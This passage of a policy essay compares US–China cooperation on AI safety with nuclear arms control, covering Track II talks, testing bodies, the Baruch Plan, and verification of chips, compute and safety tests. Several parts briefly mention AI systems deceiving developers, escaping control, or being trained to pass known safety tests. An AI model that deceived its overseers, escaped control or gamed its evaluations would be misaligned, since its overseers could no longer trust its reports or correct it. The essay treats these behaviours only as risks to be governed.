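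Thorbecke counts a dozen unofficial or semi-official discussions like this one between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. Some contacts go back further. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) discusses a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in which Edelman, a former White House official, has taken part for seven years.

American and Chinese participants do not always mean the same thing by "AI safety". In the talks that Geopolitechs describes, Americans concentrate on catastrophe and on systems that deceive people or escape control. Some have proposed that both countries build an emergency off switch into their most advanced models. Chinese participants are more concerned with chip restrictions, model registration and content rules, and they ask why a country without a national AI law should lead the discussion. These differences are a reason to keep meeting, but they also mean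 that a joint statement by a few like-minded scientists may be weak evidence of what their colleagues at home think.

As with Pugwash, it is unclear whether anyone with power is listening. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, helped oversee a joint report on safety research (Casper and Mindermann 2026, in *Singapore Consensus 2026*), but everyone involved contributed as an individual. Xue also chairs the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance, and the foreign ministry relies on his institute for advice. This gives him better access than most scientists, but according to Asia Society, the ministry lacks the rank to direct the agencies that run AI policy. Asia Society also says American officials have not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers. Xiao says direct meetings have become harder to arrange, partly because researchers fear that attending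 one could make later travel more difficult.

Zheng Nanning, a Chinese scientist, has had the most direct access of all. He briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, when Xi told it that AI posed unprecedented risks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Zheng warned publicly about loss of control that summer. It is not known whether he had given the Politburo the same warning.

### Who could brief a president

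The generals who briefed Kennedy in 1963 had technical knowledge, military rank and a regular place on the National Security Council's agenda. Asia Society argues that neither government has an equivalent for AI, because the people who know how to test models are not the people with authority.

| Body | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), United States | Tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Companies take part voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release |
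| National Nuclear Security Administration, United States | Has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024 for help with nuclear and radiological weapons | Covers only those weapons, in secret |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, China | Tests models and runs OpenCompass, a large set of shared tests | Builds models itself and has no known power to demand access to others |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Connects research institutes and represents them abroad | Does not test models |

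CAISI has the most experience of testing in the American government, and Ferguson puts its budget at $10 million. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its test results. CAISI's findings may still reach senior officials in private, but its position is much weaker than that of a committee of generals and intelligence chiefs.

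People who can speak to Trump about AI include Bessent, whose small staff has little experience with it, and Michael Kratsios, who has mainly worked to promote it. Ferguson, citing press reports, says Trump postponed the May order because of opposition from David Sacks, who had already stepped down as the White House's AI adviser. If so, Sacks, an investor with access to Trump, influenced the decision more than the government's testers did.

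China's Cyberspace Administration, which clears AI services for release, answers to a commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Asia Society thinks a warning from the regulator could therefore reach China's top leaders quickly. The agency has mainly controlled information, so it may be quicker to notice a chatbot that criticises the party than one that deceives its developers. But in September 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the Chinese research group Concordia AI, reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks.

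### Why there is no war model for AI

The best-known scientific assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Xiao suggests using its categories of risk to organise the official talks. But no leader has to attend a presentation of the report, and it covers the evidence for the whole world, whereas the war studies showed one president how many of his own citizens would die.

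Deaths are much harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear war. The staff who wrote the war studies knew from tests what a hydrogen bomb did to buildings and people, and could estimate how many bombs would arrive. The highest figure for American deaths in their 1957 report was only about twice the lowest. An estimate for loss of control of AI might multiply the chance that a system escapes, the chance that nobody stops it in time and the number of people it would then kill. If experts disagreed tenfold about each of these, their highest answer would be 1,000 times their lowest, and a president could use that range to support almost any policy.

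Misuse is easier to study. The American order of June 2026 set up secret tests of how well models can attack computer systems. Officials could combine the results with a survey of vulnerable hospitals, banks and power stations to estimate the damage an attack would do. That would resemble a war study, but the order covers only what a model can do, not what would happen to the country if someone used it.

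Experts also disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. In the survey of AI researchers described earlier, about half or more put the chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control below 10 percent. Chinese specialists are divided too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a large state-affiliated research institute that accepts loss of control as a real risk but gives it medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely to happen soon. Another report in the same issue, co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warns of risks to "even human survival". The two reports need not contradict each other, since the first ranks the danger by how soon it might come and the second by how bad it could be, but a leader who wants a reason to wait can still cite the first.

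### Does China need a Cuban missile crisis?

Soviet and American leaders came close to nuclear war in 1962, and some people doubt that China will take a shared danger seriously without a similar memory. History gives this doubt some support. Wu Riqiang, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that China approaches arms control differently because it had weaker forces and a different nuclear experience. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, he traces the Chinese bomb to American nuclear threats in the 1950s, during the Korean War and a crisis over Taiwan. In 1969 Chinese leaders also feared a Soviet nuclear attack. They therefore remember nuclear danger well, but as something stronger countries used against them. The natural lesson of such threats was to build a bomb, which suggests that China might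 respond to an American lead in AI by trying to match it.

Governments can also become alarmed without a crisis. Six years before the Cuban missile crisis, Eisenhower doubted that anyone could win a nuclear war, and Khrushchev lost sleep over nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union had any intercontinental missiles. Both had learned from briefings and tests. Some Chinese leaders also worry about AI without having lived through a disaster. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) records that one of the country's seven most senior officials warned at Davos in January 2025 about unrestrained competition in AI. In July 2026 Xi made his first known public reference to AI "loss of control", according to DigiChina's *Forum*. DigiChina cautions that he may not have been referring to Western researchers' worry that a system will pursue its own goals.

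The concern is weaker below the top leadership. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives differing accounts of the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke. Alvin Wang Graylin found that laboratories treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules and that regulators cared mostly about content. Paul Triolo saw a major change since 2025 and a growing network of institutes that can test advanced models. The two were describing different people, and safety institutes can become more capable without companies changing what they do.

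Research output supports Triolo. Chinese groups published 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to Concordia's counts in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But two single months are weak evidence of a trend, and papers do not oblige anyone to act on them. Concordia also found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year, which supports Graylin.

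### Moonshot's decision

Two Chinese companies gave something up in 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that one of them, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August because of the cybersecurity risk, although the company was also advertising the model's skill at finding flaws.

Moonshot went further in October. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable open-weight model, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company planned to publish the weights, and anyone with enough skill and computing power could then try to restore that ability through training.

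Moonshot had commercial reasons to be careful. After the release of Kimi K3, Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on foreign customers. A reputation for helping hackers would therefore be bad for business. This gave Moonshot a reason to hold something back even if it didn't share American fears or trust American companies to hold back too. But most of its customers would never miss the ability it gave up, and it kept its plan to let anyone download the model.

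## Whether the weaker side must catch up first, and what each can check

In June 1946, when no other country had an atomic bomb, the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb three years later. Chinese leaders could have similar reasons to refuse an agreement on AI. A state that is behind may fear that limits will keep it behind, and a state that cannot check whether its rival is complying may fear that the rival will cheat and pull ahead. A weaker state also needs better checks than a stronger one, because it is less able to protect itself if its rival cheats.

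### The Baruch Plan

Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the American proposal to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The committee's advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an international body to control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. This would have made checking easier. Any uranium enrichment plant run by a government would have been illegal, so an inspector who found one would not have had to work out what it was for.

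Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, added that no great power could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls this a "pinky promise" in return for intrusive inspections. A few days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out the controls.

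Each proposal required the other country to take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had its bombs. If Washington had then changed its mind, Moscow would have had neither a bomb nor any secrets. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Even if both sides had kept their word, only American scientists would have known how to make a bomb.

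*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a 2025 RAND study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz's 2025 review of 43 such works, reports RAND's lesson for AI, that a rival will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

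That is probably right, but the Baruch Plan is weak evidence for it, because Stalin might have refused a fairer plan too. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to make the talks fail, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945 and conflicts of interest around the world. By the middle of 1946 the American government had itself given up hope of international control. Soviet spies had also been passing on secrets from the American bomb project, so Stalin could expect the American monopoly to be short.

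The United Nations dissolved its commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, had much weaker powers. The RAND study contrasts this failure with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which it says became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. In 1968 the Soviet Union still had fewer long-range missiles than the United States, but enough to retaliate. This suggests that a weaker state can sign before it catches up, as long as it can protect itself if the agreement fails.

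### China as the weaker nuclear power

For decades China had far less than that. Milne cites records from 1971 and 1972 in which Henry Kissinger pointed to the American ability to destroy China's nuclear forces, and a National Security Council report said the United States had a "disarming strike capability". Even so, China kept its arsenal small and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. China thus showed long-lasting restraint without parity, although poverty and technical difficulties also limited its arsenal.

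China would not, however, sign limits on its forces. In July 2020 Fu Cong, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would be happy to join American and Russian talks the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. The American arsenal was then about 20 times as large, so his condition amounted to a refusal, but the reason he gave was the gap between the two arsenals.

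Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has described a wariness behind such answers. Many Chinese experts think that a stronger country uses arms control to preserve its advantage, so they expect it to make the first concessions. Zhao also argues that Chinese leaders have expanded the arsenal partly in the hope that the United States will treat China with more respect and accept its rise. Brezhnev wanted something similar from parity in 1972. If Zhao is right, China may become more willing to negotiate, but only after it has built more weapons.

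Milne tried to establish how vulnerable the United States and China were to each other. Earlier calculations had mostly assumed that an American attack would be a complete surprise, and had examined either Chinese missiles in silos or those on road vehicles. She modelled an attack during a crisis, with both countries' forces on alert, and included both kinds of missile. An attacker knows where a silo is and has to hit it hard enough, but it has to find a truck and track it until the warhead arrives. She found that the two countries were vulnerable to each other, but that the United States might still reduce the damage it suffered under certain conditions. The 24 experts and former officials she interviewed were also unsure that mutual vulnerability would last.

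Her calculations used Chinese forces as of about 2018. According to the Sinica Podcast, credible estimates put the arsenal at about 600 warheads in early 2025, and the Pentagon has forecast more than 1,000 by 2030. To see the effect of such growth using the strike formula from the first section, suppose that 60 Chinese warheads can reach the United States. An American first strike that destroys 95 percent of them leaves three, and if 80 percent of the survivors work and no defence stops them, two or three arrive. If China has 400 such warheads, a strike that destroys the same share leaves 20, and 16 arrive. To reduce that to two or three, the United States would have to destroy more than 99 percent of the 400.

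Glaser and Fetter argued against damage limitation partly because they expected China to offset American efforts. They also thought those efforts would convince Beijing that American intentions were hostile. China's build-up has strengthened the first argument, but Washington remains unpersuaded. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress urged the United States to prepare for two nuclear rivals of similar strength, Russia and China.

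American policy has since moved further from acceptance. In 2010 the Pentagon wrote that strategic stability with China was as important as stability with other major powers, which Milne reads as only a hint that China could retaliate. For years American governments described their missile defences as protection against smaller states such as North Korea, and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger shield, later called Golden Dome, that would also protect against missiles from equally strong rivals. Like Reagan's project, it makes sense only to someone who thinks the United States can stop being vulnerable to those rivals.

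China's build-up has also changed the nuclear order from two-sided to three-sided, according to CNAS (2025), a research institute in Washington. The Belfer Center at Harvard warned of worsening relations among the nuclear powers as the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces neared its end. The treaty expired in February 2026. Parity is harder to define among three states. If each insists on matching the other two combined, no set of force sizes can satisfy them all. The Quincy Institute, which favours a restrained American foreign policy, argues that nuclear cooperation is still in the interest of all three, but this does not show that they are about to try again.

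### How far behind Chinese AI is

The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI depends on the measure. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from about six to twelve months. One Chinese model scored far below the best American models on hacking tests, but another beat one of them, according to its maker. China trails by a factor of 50 in chip production, according to McGuire's figures.

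American export controls account for part of the gap in chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the leading American designer, then produced weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the United States tightened the rules to cover those too. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the chips it had been allowed to sell there. The controls have probably slowed Chinese laboratories, but they have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips. They also let the United States partly decide how far behind China is, which is a poor starting point for an agreement between equals.

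Open-weight models narrow the gap, because anyone can download an ability that cost its developer a fortune to create. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that people can copy models freely and that a shortage of chips may not hold a country back for long. Open weights also let Washington examine China's released models more closely than Beijing can examine American ones. An American laboratory can download the newest open-weight Chinese model and test it on its own computers within hours. American companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves, so Chinese researchers can only send requests to those models, and only where the company allows it. A Chinese company could, however, release one model and keep a better one private.

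The difference in ability between two countries can also grow while the leader stays the same number of months ahead. Suppose the best models' ability on some measure doubles every eight months. A country eight months behind then has half the leader's ability. If AI speeds up AI research and the doubling time falls to two months, the same eight-month delay leaves that country with a sixteenth. Two governments that agreed to freeze their positions would have to specify whether they meant the delay or the difference in ability. Otherwise, they could find within a year that they had agreed to different things.

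Nuclear parity could become stable because extra weapons eventually added little. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of retaliating, and that AI has no obvious point of this kind. AI Frontiers similarly argues that even one old bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises continuously, and last year's model may be worth little against this year's. If so, AI has no equivalent of the few hundred warheads that let a weaker state stop worrying about the exact balance.

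China may not need to catch up in AI first, because it already has nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or build a perfect defence. The attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its missiles at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade such a rival. If he is right, China's nuclear build-up makes an AI agreement less dangerous for China, even one that leaves it behind in AI.

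Fearon's argument covers only conquest, and a country with much better AI might still dominate the other's economy or subvert its politics. Leaders would also have to believe the argument. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology. Rendall and colleagues add that groundless fears of a disarming strike could make a government quick to shoot in a crisis.

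Parity matters much less for loss of control. A laboratory in second place can release a system that escapes, and people in both countries would be exposed to it. So the weaker side has reason to be cautious even before it catches up, though it may still refuse any remedy that seems designed to keep it weak.

### Counting silos and counting chips

The 1972 treaty relied on satellites, and satellites still reveal a good deal about nuclear forces. In 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite photographs to find about 300 missile silos that China was building in its northern and western deserts. The photographs did not show how many of the silos would hold missiles, but silos can at least be counted, because they have only one use and do not move.

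An agreement on AI could cover several things that differ in how easily a rival can see them.

| What to check | Possible method | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Satellites | Number and position | Warheads, accuracy, empty silos |
| Data centres | Satellites, electricity use | Size and rough computing power | What the chips are doing |
| Chips | Sales records, visits | Who has how many | Smuggled chips, rented chips abroad |
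| Training runs | Usage reports, records kept by the chips | Rough amount of computing | Runs split between sites, better methods |
| Safety tests | Shared tests, observers | How one model behaved | Later changes, hidden abilities, other models |

Suppose that two governments agreed to allow no training run above 2 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector sees a data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumes that they reach 40 percent of this in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the amount of computing is:

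100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

The company broke the limit if it trained one model the whole time, but if it spent half the time answering customers' questions, the run took about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations and was legal. The building looks the same from above in both cases, so the inspector would need the company's records or a trustworthy log from the chips.

The limit would also go out of date. If researchers found ways each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing, the governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep the same model out of reach. Negotiators took two and a half years to complete the agreements of 1972, longer than the year between these cuts.

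Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests starting with national rules. Governments would require data centres to report how customers use them, and would require companies to get approval at set points. An international agency would then monitor the national systems. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks a nuclear-style system may suit AI that needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. Hatz describes work by Mauricio Baker, who argues that checking AI could become no harder than the problems arms controllers have already solved, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues favour controls on computing, but point out that chips emit no radiation for detectors to find, and that hardware controls do little once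 somebody has published a model's weights.

Safety tests would serve an agreement's purpose more directly than counting chips, because the danger lies in what a model does. An observer could confirm which model was tested. A computer can turn a model's weights into a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. A matching code would show that the company later released the same model, but not whether it had a second, more dangerous one. A laboratory that knew the questions could also train its model to pass. Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of AI as imprecise and often off target.

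Better checks would require more intrusion. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. This could help with rules about weapons, but it would do little about loss of control, because the system that escapes might be civilian.

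Intrusive inspections hurt the weaker side more. When Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, Soviet secrecy hid how few he had, and inspectors would have revealed the shortage. Inspectors who counted chips in Chinese data centres would learn how many had got past American export controls, and Washington could use the figures to close the gaps. Beijing would have good reason to demand relief from the controls before it let anyone count. American sceptics worry about enforcement, and NIPP says that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to block their enforcement at home. Trade disputes are weak evidence of how China would respond to a danger that threatens both sides, but this concern is why few people in Washington would settle for a promise.

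Knowing more about a rival can also make a race more dangerous. In the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, rivals who discover that the gap between them is narrow cut corners to get ahead. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Both could be right at different times, since openness may prevent panic over a breakthrough that hasn't happened but still encourage rivals to rush when they really are close. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager think limits backed by checks would deal with more of the risks, but doubt that they would work for advanced AI. They see more precedent for a club of leading states that restricts the spread of the technology and agrees on how to use it.

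### What rivals can share

Some cooperation needs no inspection. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States managed to help rivals and distrusted partners make their nuclear weapons safer. His main example of success is the permissive action link, a coded lock that American officials told their Soviet counterparts about during the Cold War.

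The early locks used a simple principle: a switch in the arming circuit stayed open until someone entered the right numbers. A Soviet engineer who understood the idea could design a version for Soviet weapons without seeing an American one, and neither country had to reveal how its bombs worked. Later locks were part of the warhead's inner design, so that anyone who tried to bypass them would disable the weapon. An American engineer could not have explained those properly without discussing the warhead itself. Ding finds that to share complex technology like this, experts have to work together for a long time rather than just pass on a description, and each side has to trust the other with information that could expose its weaknesses.

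AI safety methods also differ in how much sharing them reveals. A government could explain in a few pages how it reports incidents, or why two people should have to approve any copying of a model's weights, and its rival could adopt the practice in private. A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity is more like the later locks, because showing that it works would require researchers to run it on an advanced model and discuss how that model was built. The side with the better model would give away more by doing this, while its rival would reveal how far behind it was.

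American and Chinese nuclear laboratories have tried the harder kind of cooperation. They began exchanges in the 1990s, and in July 1998 they jointly demonstrated methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. The exchanges collapsed within a year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Sandia National Laboratories, which took part in such work, now proposes that the US national laboratories help run talks on AI with China. The laboratories have the right experience, but they also guard the country's nuclear secrets, so another spying scandal could end the talks as quickly as the last one ended the exchanges.
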